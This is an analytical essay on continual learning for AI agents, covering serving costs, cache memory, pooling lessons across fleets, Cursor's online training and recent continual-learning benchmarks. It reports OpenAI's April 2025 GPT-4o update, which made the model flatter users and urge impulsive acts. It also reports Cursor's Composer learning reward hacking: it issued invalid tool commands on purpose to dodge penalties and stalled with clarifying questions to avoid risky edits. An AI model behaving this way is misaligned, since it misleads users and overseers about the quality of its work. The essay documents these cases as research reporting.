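Those two million chips would also spend most of their time waiting for data. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do a little arithmetic with each, and the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. Two H100s can together read about 6.7 terabytes a second, so they need about 21 milliseconds to read 140 gigabytes of weights. If they serve only one agent, they produce one token in that time.

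Now suppose the same two chips handle short sessions for 20 agents. They read the weights once, use them for all 20 sessions, and produce 20 tokens in little more time than one would take. Engineers call this batched serving. If each agent had its own full set of weights, the developer would need 40 chips to produce the same output.

Small add-ons keep most of the saving. The chips still read the shared 140 gigabytes once, then read another 0.41 gigabytes for each of the 20 firms, which adds about 6%. A developer could give every customer a separately trained agent without using many more chips, as long as what the agent needed to learn fit into the add-on. What it needed to learn about pallet deposits probably would fit, but everything a senior bookkeeper knows might not.

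Some customers might pay for their own full set of weights anyway. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche imagines companies each keeping a constantly updated model trained on their code, documents and internal messages. He points out that firms already pay more than $200,000 for a senior engineer, and thinks that even one task lasting several days could justify separate weights. This would make a sudden jump across the whole fleet less likely. Each company's agent might improve quickly, but the developer would have many different models to upgrade, and a change that helped one might not help another.

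Learning during use requires additional computation and memory. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Learning from that token takes about four more, because the program has to work backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. For the 70-billion-weight model, that raises the work from 140 billion operations per token to 420 billion. Adam, a standard training method, also keeps two running averages for every weight. At 32 bits each, these take up 560 gigabytes, four times the size of the model.

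The Google designs Knoche describes reduce this extra work by different amounts. Titans needs the extra work, and a running record, only for its memory module. Hope can change almost all its weights during a session, so it saves less. If every agent in a fleet learned from every token by ordinary training, and computing power were the limit, the same chips could run only about a third as many agents. Epoch's estimate of 7 million digital workers for autumn 2025 would fall to 2.3 million. Knoche expects shared updates to come first, and these would avoid nearly all of this reduction.

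### The cost of keeping everything in context

An agent could also keep its entire work history in the context window without changing its weights. For every token in the window, a model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the cache's size for Llama 3 70B as 320 kilobytes per token. The manager's explanation of pallet deposits might be 50 tokens long, which would take up a few hundred bytes as text and 16 megabytes in the cache.

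Patel compares this with what the same model stores from its training. The developer trained its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, on 15 trillion tokens, so the space per token is

70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits.

That is about 35 million times less than the cache uses. The smaller figure is only the model's size divided by the amount of text. It doesn't measure how much the model retains from any one token, since much of that text is repetitive. Still, the gap helps explain why models learn so well within a session and why that kind of learning takes so much memory to keep. The cache can hold the details of every invoice, while training has to fit a vast number of documents into the same weights.

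At Epoch's figure of 240,000 tokens for a day of human thought, six months of work (125 working days) comes to 30 million tokens. Llama 3's cache for these would take up 9.6 terabytes, about 69 times the size of the model. Agents run in a batch couldn't share this memory, because each has its own history. Patel concludes that a cache that keeps growing as the model learns from more users isn't scalable, although he mentions methods that compress the cache or read only part of it. Newer designs can also use much less memory than Llama 3, which dates from 2024.

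Long contexts would also slow upgrades. The cache contains results computed with the old weights, so a model with new weights generally has to reread the whole history. A new model can read written notes straight away. Claude Code loads at most 25 kilobytes of notes at the start of a session, so the notes loaded by a million agents would fit into 25 gigabytes. A fleet that learned mainly through notes would be the easiest to upgrade, since each agent could keep what it had learned and the new model could make better use of it.

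### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model flattered users too much, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

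OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It had taken about two years and four months to reach that number, according to IT之家's table of the company's announcements. The update went out to the same service in about a day, an example of the deployment overhang. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively.

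Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy, because a trial that measures whether people like the answers will tend to approve a model that training has made too agreeable.

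By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took around 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day.

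Spreading the update and removing it each took about a day. Most of the time in between went on noticing the fault and deciding how to respond. The fault was unusually easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations and people complained about it in public. If an update taught ten thousand accounting agents to book refundable deposits as costs, customers might not find out until the end of the quarter. Being able to restore the old weights in a day wouldn't help much until they did.

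Restoring the weights also wouldn't undo what agents had already done, such as sending payments. Notes written by the faulty version would stay in the memory bank, where the restored version would load them the next morning. If agents were learning all the time, the developer would also have to decide which earlier version to restore. OpenAI began its rollback four days after it began its rollout, which would be enough time for 19 new versions on Cursor's five-hour cycle. Restoring the version from before the fault would discard anything useful the later versions had learned.

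## How much would agents gain by pooling what they learn?

Agents would probably gain a good deal by pooling lessons that many of them need, and much less by pooling lessons specific to one workplace. Nobody seems to have measured the gain for a whole job such as bookkeeping. The best-documented products that learn from their users have learned fairly narrow things, such as when to suggest a line of code, and the gains have been modest.

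### From many jobs to one model

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes how pooling might work, an idea suggested to him by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents do jobs and bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model. The developer then distils those lessons into the model in batches, by training it to behave as the experienced agents do. The agents could be specialists that share a core reasoning ability and carry only the extra knowledge their jobs require.

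With ten thousand accounts agents, one round might go like this:

1. Each agent works for a week, and its context window fills up with invoices, mistakes and managers' corrections.
2. The developer's software selects the sessions worth learning from.
3. A training program adjusts the central model's weights until it works as well as the agents did at the end of their week, but without their context.
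4. The developer tests the new model and sends it to all ten thousand firms.

Patel describes the middle steps in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a person might work with an agent for a full week and then give it a thumbs up or thumbs down, and that the model would learn from the weeks that got a thumbs up. This filter is crude because a manager who approves a week may not have noticed that the agent booked the brewery's keg deposits as costs, and the central model could then learn that mistake too.

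One training method he describes, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that still has the week's context and a student that doesn't. The student attempts a task, and at each token the program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token. Suppose the task is to book a haulier's deposit. The student gives "shipping costs" a probability of 80% as the account, while the teacher, which has the manager's explanation in its context, gives it 3%. Training moves the student's probability towards the teacher's. After enough adjustments, the student should book the deposit correctly without the explanation.

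The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earned a reward. It requires a way to check the result, and it may give only one score for a long piece of work. Self-distillation doesn't need that check and gives feedback at every token. It also avoids training the model to recite the whole week's transcript, which isn't how a bookkeeper gets better at the job. But the student can learn only what the teacher picked up during the session. And if the student makes an error early on, the rest of the feedback is on work that builds on a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made. Patel thinks developers can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the work from the error onwards.

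### When lessons conflict

Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 firms put refundable deposits into a separate account, while 3,000 very small ones book them as costs and record the refund as income. If the training material doesn't show which kind of firm it came from, no single model can satisfy both groups. It will probably follow the majority, and agents at the 3,000 small firms will then do the opposite of what their managers taught them. It would be safer to keep each firm's own practice in its notes, along with its prices.

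Averaging has a similar effect. A developer could train a small add-on for each firm by low-rank adaptation and then average the changes. A change that all ten thousand firms need survives at full strength, while a change that only one firm needs shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its size. The developer also has to average the right thing. Each add-on is a product of two matrices, BA, and for two firms, averaging the Bs and the As separately before multiplying them gives

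¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms combine half of one firm's add-on with half of the other's, and neither firm trained those halves to work together.

Lessons from different jobs can also interfere with each other. An agent that handles complaints might learn to refund small sums without arguing, while one that chases unpaid bills learns to hold firm. A large model can usually tell from its instructions which job it is doing, so interference is most likely when the two jobs involve similar situations, such as a customer emailing to dispute a £40 charge. If the developer trains the model on one job after another, catastrophic forgetting can make this worse.

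A model's capacity may also limit the gains from pooling. In a conversation published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer, argue that this capacity is finite. They say that devoting Composer's capacity to software engineering made it both better at the task and more efficient to run. If that holds for other work, companies have a reason to keep several specialised models, each of which would pool lessons from only part of the fleet.

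### The first thousand agents and the next

Patel expects diminishing returns even among agents that do the same job. In his December 2025 essay, he supposes that each of the first thousand consulting agents learns a lot from its work and that the next thousand learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of agents.

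As an illustration, suppose an agent's error rate is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of agents whose lessons it has. Going from one agent to a thousand multiplies the error rate by

1,000^−0.1 = 10^−0.3 ≈ 0.50,

so a thousandfold increase halves it. The next thousand agents take it only from 50% of the original level to 47%, and reaching 25% takes a million. The exponent is invented, though, and the result depends heavily on it. With 0.3 in place of 0.1, the first thousand agents would remove 87% of the errors.

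Halving the error rate can also make a large difference on long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.5%, it completes the task about 61% of the time.

Diminishing returns make it less likely that gains would keep accelerating as the fleet grows, but they don't rule out a sudden jump at the start. If 100,000 agents were already at work when pooling began, then by the same formula the error rate would fall to about 32% of the single-agent level as soon as the developer merged their lessons. Doubling the fleet after that would remove only about 7% of the remaining errors. The deployment overhang would then produce one large improvement followed by slow progress.

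### One agent in a million

A commenter on Patel's essay replied that lots of jobs have long tails, meaning many situations that are each rare but together matter a good deal. The commenter expected that in AI research, even the billionth copy would see important things that all the others had missed.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance each year of meeting a particular kind of fraud, in which someone forges a haulier's letterhead to change its bank details. If the agents' chances are independent, the chance that at least one of N agents meets it is

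1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N.

This is about 0.1% for a thousand agents and about 63% for a million. If there were 10,000 different events that rare, a fleet of a thousand would meet about ten of them in a year, and a fleet of a million about 6,300.

All 10,000 events together would affect only about one agent in a hundred each year. Whether they are worth preparing for depends on what they cost. An odd kind of credit note might cost the wholesaler a few pounds, while a large payment to a forged account could put it out of business. The reader also pointed out that fully replacing a person is very different from helping one. A firm whose agent can handle all but the strangest 1% of invoices still needs someone to handle the rest, so the last few lessons might be worth more to it than the thousands before them.

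Patel's power law and the reader's long tail could describe the same curve. Rank the situations in a job from most common to rarest, and suppose the frequency of the kth is proportional to k^−a, where a is greater than 1. After N encounters, the agents will mostly have met the situations with a frequency above about 1/N, which are roughly the first N^(1/a) in the ranking. The share of the work made up of situations they haven't met falls roughly as N^−(1 − 1/a). If a is 1.11, that is N^−0.1, as in the earlier example. A heavy tail therefore produces the slow improvement that Patel expects, and the improvement never quite stops. The remaining disagreement is about how much the rare cases are worth.

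### Too little experience at one firm

A million agents would together encounter the forged letter once a year on average, which would give the developer a single example. Training is too sample-inefficient for a model to learn much from an event that rare.

The main obstacle in Patel's June 2026 essay is that one session may contain more than enough for a person to learn from, but too little to train a better model. He concludes that every successful product with online learning has had to learn the same thing across millions of users, and he hadn't seen one that learned different things for different users.

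Suppose a model needed 50,000 corrections before it handled deposits reliably. A wholesaler whose manager made five a week would take about 190 years to supply them, while ten thousand such firms would supply them in a week. Pooling works for deposits because all the firms are teaching roughly the same lesson. It wouldn't help the model learn how this wholesaler likes to deal with its oldest customer, since the other 9,999 firms have no examples of that.

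An anonymous commenter on the December essay argues that even if AI systems needed a thousand times as much data as a person to get good at something, tens of thousands of copies could collect it, and the group would learn faster than people. The commenter makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Patel's own examples are building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. A developer can give a thousand agents the same programming problem and compare their attempts, but it can't rerun an election with one speech changed. The result may also take months or years.

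Patel's most speculative way round the obstacle is "dreaming", in which the AI system would build a simulation from a little real experience, practise in it and use the results to change its weights. His example is EfficientZero, which plays dozens of simulated games for each real step and would probably beat a novice if both had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. An accounts agent might likewise turn one forged letter into a thousand practice cases. If that worked, a single firm could supply enough experience to train its own agent, and one agent's rare discovery would be much more useful to the rest of the fleet. But the agent would have to simulate a fraudster's behaviour realistically, which is far harder than simulating an Atari game.

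### What Cursor's models learned from their users

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on whether users accept. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for a suggestion is

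0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor has to calculate each update to its Tab model from choices made by the current version, so it must release one update before it can collect data for the next. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per round.

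The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. That must have made Tab less annoying, but it is a much smaller change than learning a new job.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues report gains from real-time training in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Edits by Composer 1.5 stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't say how many five-hour rounds produced them, so it is hard to tell how fast the gains would add up.

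In training, Composer also learned two kinds of reward hacking, or ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor's system originally discarded any example in which Composer gave a tool an invalid command, so Composer learned to give one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task and be penalized. Cursor then began counting such commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose rewards for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before Composer had almost stopped editing.

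Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. This seems right for programmers, who typically gave feedback within an hour of an edit. It is less reassuring for bookkeeping, where an agent that asked about every awkward invoice might please a cautious manager for months. With pooling, every other firm's agent could pick up the same habit in the next release.

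### How long a lead would last

Patel agrees that a company that suddenly had a complete solution to continual learning might win outright. But he expects rivals to work out how each partial advance was built and soon improve on it. He also notes that competition between the leading developers has stayed fierce, even though people expected data from chat users, and later synthetic data, to give one company a growing lead.

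The method does look easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives instructions for an open-source version of Cursor's loop, from the accept-or-reject signal to the A/B test. But a rival can't copy Cursor's customers, and the loop doesn't work without data from users. Greylock, an investor in AI start-ups, disagrees with Patel. Its *RL in Real Life* calls learning from users the biggest self-reinforcing advantage a product can have, though Greylock has a financial interest in that being true.

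Cursor's record fits Patel's view better so far. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company's later model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Data from users may have helped Cursor get that close to a much larger developer, but it didn't put Composer ahead. Much of the improvement also came from other methods. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the two companies jointly trained Grok 4.7. Cursor's description of that model emphasises a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

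If developers copied each other's methods quickly, one company would be less likely to end up with all the best agents, but a jump in danger would be no less likely. If three developers adopted the same method within a few months, three fleets of agents would improve instead of one.

### Smaller pools in late 2026

Several start-ups now sell this kind of retraining to other companies. Customers of one, Trajectory, take an open-weight model, connect it to their product and retrain it on feedback from use, Inc. Russia reports. They include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Rogo, which uses the platform to teach models about valuing businesses. According to MediaPost, Trajectory retrains models weekly and hopes to move to hourly updates, or even to an update after every interaction. Its method can learn from sessions with older versions of a model, AI Engineer reports, so unlike Tab, it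 doesn't need fresh data for every update. Each customer chooses the training data and approves the new model before release.

This is more specialised than Cursor's training, but it doesn't clearly overcome Patel's obstacle. Harvey can still pool experience from the many lawyers it serves, while a single wholesaler would provide far less.

MetaClaw, a research system from four American universities, comes closer to learning from one user. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes how the system turns each failure into a written rule for later tasks. MetaClaw also trains a small add-on to the model's weights when the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or scheduled to be in a meeting. In a test with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, the rules alone improved the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, by up to 32% in relative terms.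 Every version did much worse after day 25, as the tasks got harder. Because the workdays were simulated, the test doesn't measure how well MetaClaw would learn from a real manager's corrections.

Other companies do not change the main model. Devotion AI Labs, for example, is building a separate model that learns how an organisation works and uses that knowledge to improve the prompts it sends to a leading model, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026).

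Agents can also pool lessons as text. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed Cursor's software Grok Build in November 2026, and that in the command-line version, agents in the same session can message each other and share discoveries. The user can follow these exchanges and step in. Sharing lessons this way across a whole fleet might be the best way to handle a one-in-a-million event, because one agent could write a warning about the forged letter and all the others could load it the same day, without any training. This would work only for lessons that can be put into words, and only where customers' contracts allowed the warning to leave the firm.

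## Is continual learning one breakthrough or many partial ones?

So far, continual learning looks like several partial abilities, and progress in one hasn't reliably improved the others. An agent can store a fact for months and still fail to apply it, or pick up a new rule quickly and forget it when the work changes. This makes a single decisive breakthrough less likely, but abilities that each improve gradually could still combine to make an agent useful quite suddenly.

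### What GPT-3 started

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that continual learning would develop gradually, as in-context learning did. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a language model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context window. But GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and developers have been enlarging context windows and improving models' comprehension ever since. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly 2 million tokens, according to Transformer, about a thousand times as many. Patel expected developers to release something they called continual learning in 2026, and he thought it would count as real progress. He thought learning as good as a person's might take another 5 to 10 years, until some time between late 2030 and late 2035.

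GPT-3 is a better example of a capability improving slowly than of one arriving slowly. It was far better than GPT-2 at learning from examples, which surprised many researchers, but most other people noticed only when ChatGPT came out two and a half years later. A first version of continual learning could reach the public much sooner, because a leading developer can now upgrade all its deployed agents in a day or two. Patel's forecast therefore depends on the first version being weak.

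He still expects developers to have made significant progress on continual learning by 2030. He thinks their models will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by then but won't have automated all office work.

### Five abilities behind one correction

Suppose the wholesaler's manager explains pallet deposits once, and the explanation is still improving the agent's work six months later. The agent would have needed to:

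- retain the fact that this haulier charges £12 a pallet
- acquire the skill of recognising refundable money, so that it also books the brewery's kegs correctly
- choose what to keep, which includes the deposit rule but not the manager's remark that she is away on Friday
- avoid forgetting how to do VAT returns
- learn from sparse feedback, because a busy manager might point out only one mistake in ten

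An ordinary database does the first of these perfectly and none of the others. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that learning from an experience takes adaptation and transfer to new situations as well as recall. It attributes to this gap between recall and learning the failures of current memory systems after long delays, when memories interfere with each other, or when the environment changes.

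Lampinen divides the problem differently in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay from May 2026. Besides catastrophic forgetting, he discusses loss of plasticity, in which a network's earlier learning makes it worse at learning anything new. An accounts agent with this problem would remember everything about VAT but take longer and longer to learn each new supplier's habits. Lampinen says common training techniques substantially reduce loss of plasticity. Some researchers think it is partly an artefact of experiments that switch abruptly from one task to another.

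Lampinen thinks language models are weakest at positive transfer, where learning one thing makes the next thing easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as you would expect after that much training. If he is right, a model that no longer forgets could still be a mediocre learner.

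He sees two ways forward and doesn't choose between them. Combining existing methods might be enough. An agent would write notes, retrieve them when needed, and have the useful ones trained into its weights. The main obstacles would then be practical, such as the cost of updating weights often or separately for each user, and they would shrink as models got cheaper. Alternatively, developers might have to remove the hard boundary between a model's context and its weights. Brains have no such boundary, since connections between neurons change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime. Combining existing methods would probably bring steady progress, whereas a design without the boundary could arrive as a breakthrough.

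### Forty questions about a strange database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience by giving them sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews with obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and reformat some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

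They run each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting every problem afresh. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

(score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 0.20 out of 1 without experience and 0.40 with it has improved by 0.20 of a possible 0.80, a gain of 25%. The best system's gain was about that large.

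| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
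| A notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in the context window | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Full history in the context window | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. That seems slightly too strong, because Mem0, a dedicated memory system, matches full history when both use GPT-5.4. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 leads 22.4% to 18.9%, though differences of a few points probably don't mean much. The sequences also contain only 12 to 120 problems each, whereas an agent that kept its full history at a real job would eventually fill its context window.

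The researchers also split each gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the agent has to carry over whatever is still true. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, as the agent adapts. Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable learner when it kept a notepad, but it didn't adapt as well to new information. With its full history in context, it adapted quickly. GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from seeing the same kind of problem repeatedly. This is some of the clearest evidence that keeping lessons and adapting are separate abilities, since Sonnet 4.6 was better at one or the other depending on the software around it.

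Agents also learned much more in some fields than in others. Claude Code gained 65.1% in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the strange database. Even the top-ranked system learned very little about beating a poker opponent with exploitable habits, working in an unfamiliar codebase, or estimating patients' survival from a series of clinical studies. Experts had judged the pattern in the survival data learnable, but the agents seemed to pick up spurious correlations instead.

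Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI calls continual learning a distraction for researchers and argues that developers will get something indistinguishable from it by scaling up existing systems. The benchmark results give him little support. Claude Opus 4.7 cost more to run than Sonnet 4.6 and gained less, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Opus and Pro also had lower total scores, so having less left to learn is unlikely to explain their smaller gains. But two pairs of models on one benchmark are weak evidence, and newer models could show a different pattern.

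### When a saved lesson does harm

How well a test measures learning depends heavily on how much its tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. The controlled sequences were designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or ways of working would be useful later, while the naive ones were not. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they learned on the controlled sequences, but hardly at all on the naive ones. On naive sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse.

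Most jobs fall in between. The haulier's invoices closely resemble each other, but a dispute with a customer may have little in common with the last one. An agent at the wholesaler would probably learn less than controlled sequences suggest and more than naive ones suggest.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a saved lesson can make an agent perform worse. A coding agent fixes a program that fails at the end of a list and saves a rule about checking boundaries. Later it loads that rule while fixing a program that puts items in the wrong order, and the irrelevant advice can hurt its performance. This isn't catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, because the model's weights never change, but the agent still becomes worse at something it used to do well.

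Developers can guard against such losses by retesting old abilities after every change. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026), a technical report from the company RELAI, found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the process included this kind of retesting. If that holds generally, faster learning will require faster testing, and testing could limit the pace of learning.

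### Opus 5 takes an exam

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), written by more than 50 professionals, tested the most recent models with published results. It has 120 tasks, each made up of five successive assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security, and writes a notice for customers, using its earlier results in later assignments. To pass an assignment and reach the next one, the agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. The agents could keep notes and skills from one task to the next, but their weights stayed fixed.

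Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, cleared 42.17% of the 600 levels on the first attempt. With feedback and a second attempt, it cleared 47.67%, and it finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 27.83% to 33.17%.

These scores look low, but they don't show how much the agents learned. Suppose an agent learned nothing and had the same 75% chance of passing every level it reached. It would finish all five levels

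0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

of the time, and it would clear about 46% of the levels overall, because a failure also rules out every later level in the task. Those figures are close to the ones for Opus 5 with a second attempt. The later assignments have longer checklists and build on earlier work, so an agent might need to learn a good deal just to keep passing at the same rate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to erase what the agent had saved before each task and compare the scores, as the exam's own description acknowledges.

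The second attempts provide a little evidence about learning from sparse feedback. After a failure, the agent was told only which broad category of the checklist it had failed, as if a manager had said that something was wrong with the shipping accounts. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 percentage points, Opus 5 by 5.5 and the median system by 5.3. Qwen3.8-Max got further in the early levels but completed no more tasks than before. Part of the improvement must come from having another try, which would help even without feedback.

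The software around the model affected scores more than the feedback did. Six models each took the exam in two agent programs, and with second attempts they averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better agent software could therefore improve agents that run on existing models, without a breakthrough in how models learn.

### What the new methods supply

Neither *Continual Learning Bench* nor the *Continual Learning Exam* has results for systems that change their weights as they work. The best-known methods for doing this each address only some of the five abilities.

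Titans, the Google design with a memory module that updates itself, mainly helps a model retain what it learns. It also chooses what to keep by how surprising the information is, but surprising information isn't always important. A misspelt supplier's name might be more surprising than a small change to the supplier's bank details. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche reports that a version trained for the purpose stayed above 90% accuracy on a test of combining facts scattered through a million tokens. The largest Titans model was trained on only 30 billion tokens, about a five-hundredth of the text used for Llama 3 70B.

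Hope, with its faster and slower blocks of weights, adds some protection against forgetting. For the experiment with Manchu and Kalamang, the researchers built a variant of Hope from an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. This variant is more encouraging than the much smaller version they trained from scratch, because it suggests that developers could adapt models they already have. Ordinary models still beat the from-scratch version at recalling details from short texts.

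On-policy self-distillation, which uses a teacher and a student copy of the same model, helps models acquire skills. Lampinen considers this kind of distillation an effective way to move information from context into weights, but he points out that developers can't distil every context, so someone still has to choose which sessions are worth distilling.

A developer might combine all three, though Knoche says it's unclear how best to build Titans and Hope into leading models.

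### How small gains could add up to a jump

Partial progress doesn't have to feel gradual to an employer. Suppose a correction is still useful after six months only if all five abilities work, and each works 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they all work is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

If developers raise one ability to 95%, the total rises to 12%. As they do the same for the rest, one at a time, it rises to 19%, 31%, 49% and finally 77%. The first improvement adds less than 5 percentage points and the last adds more than 28, although each is the same size. Patel makes a related point when he says that office work has "O-ring dynamics", meaning that one weak part can ruin the whole, as when the failure of an O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

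The calculation probably overstates how sudden the jump would be. People can fill in for a missing ability. A manager could decide which notes the agent should keep, for example. Companies would then get some value from an agent that still lacked part of the ability to learn, and the last improvement would save the manager's time rather than make the agent usable for the first time.

Another possible threshold is the cost of teaching. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel answers that nobody can afford a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory. If it cost £20,000 to train a model to do something worth £2,000 a year, few firms would bother. If an agent could learn the task from an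 hour's explanation, thousands of small tasks would become worth handing over. The change would be sudden only if the cost of teaching fell suddenly. If it halved every year, firms would hand over the most valuable tasks first and the rest later.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes, gives a reason why many jobs could become automatable at around the same time. He points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy quickly, and argues that human-level AI could do the same. Such immigrants work out what they need to learn as they go, without anyone listing it in advance, which makes their learning open-ended. An agent that could learn this way in a wholesaler's office could probably also do it in a law firm.

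The *Continual Learning Exam* divides this ability into five tiers. At the lowest, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when. At the second, the agent decides this itself within a familiar kind of work. At the third, it can apply its way of learning to an unfamiliar field without people redesigning it. Current agents such as Codex are at the lowest tier, with some signs of the second. Byrnes's immigrant would be at the third or higher.

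Nobody knows how much of each component an agent needs to go from a slow learner to a good employee, or what score on *Continual Learning Bench* would mark that point. It could be 40% or 90%. Developers might therefore cross the threshold unexpectedly, or keep improving their agents for years without reaching it.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, combines many small steps with a breakthrough. According to a comment under Patel's December essay, developers in the scenario go from updating their models every few months to monthly and then weekly. A more principled method that learns more like a person follows partway through 2027, after AI systems have sped up research. The commenter still expects something like this, but later, and thinks automated research will shorten the last 5 to 15 years of work to 1 to 3 years.

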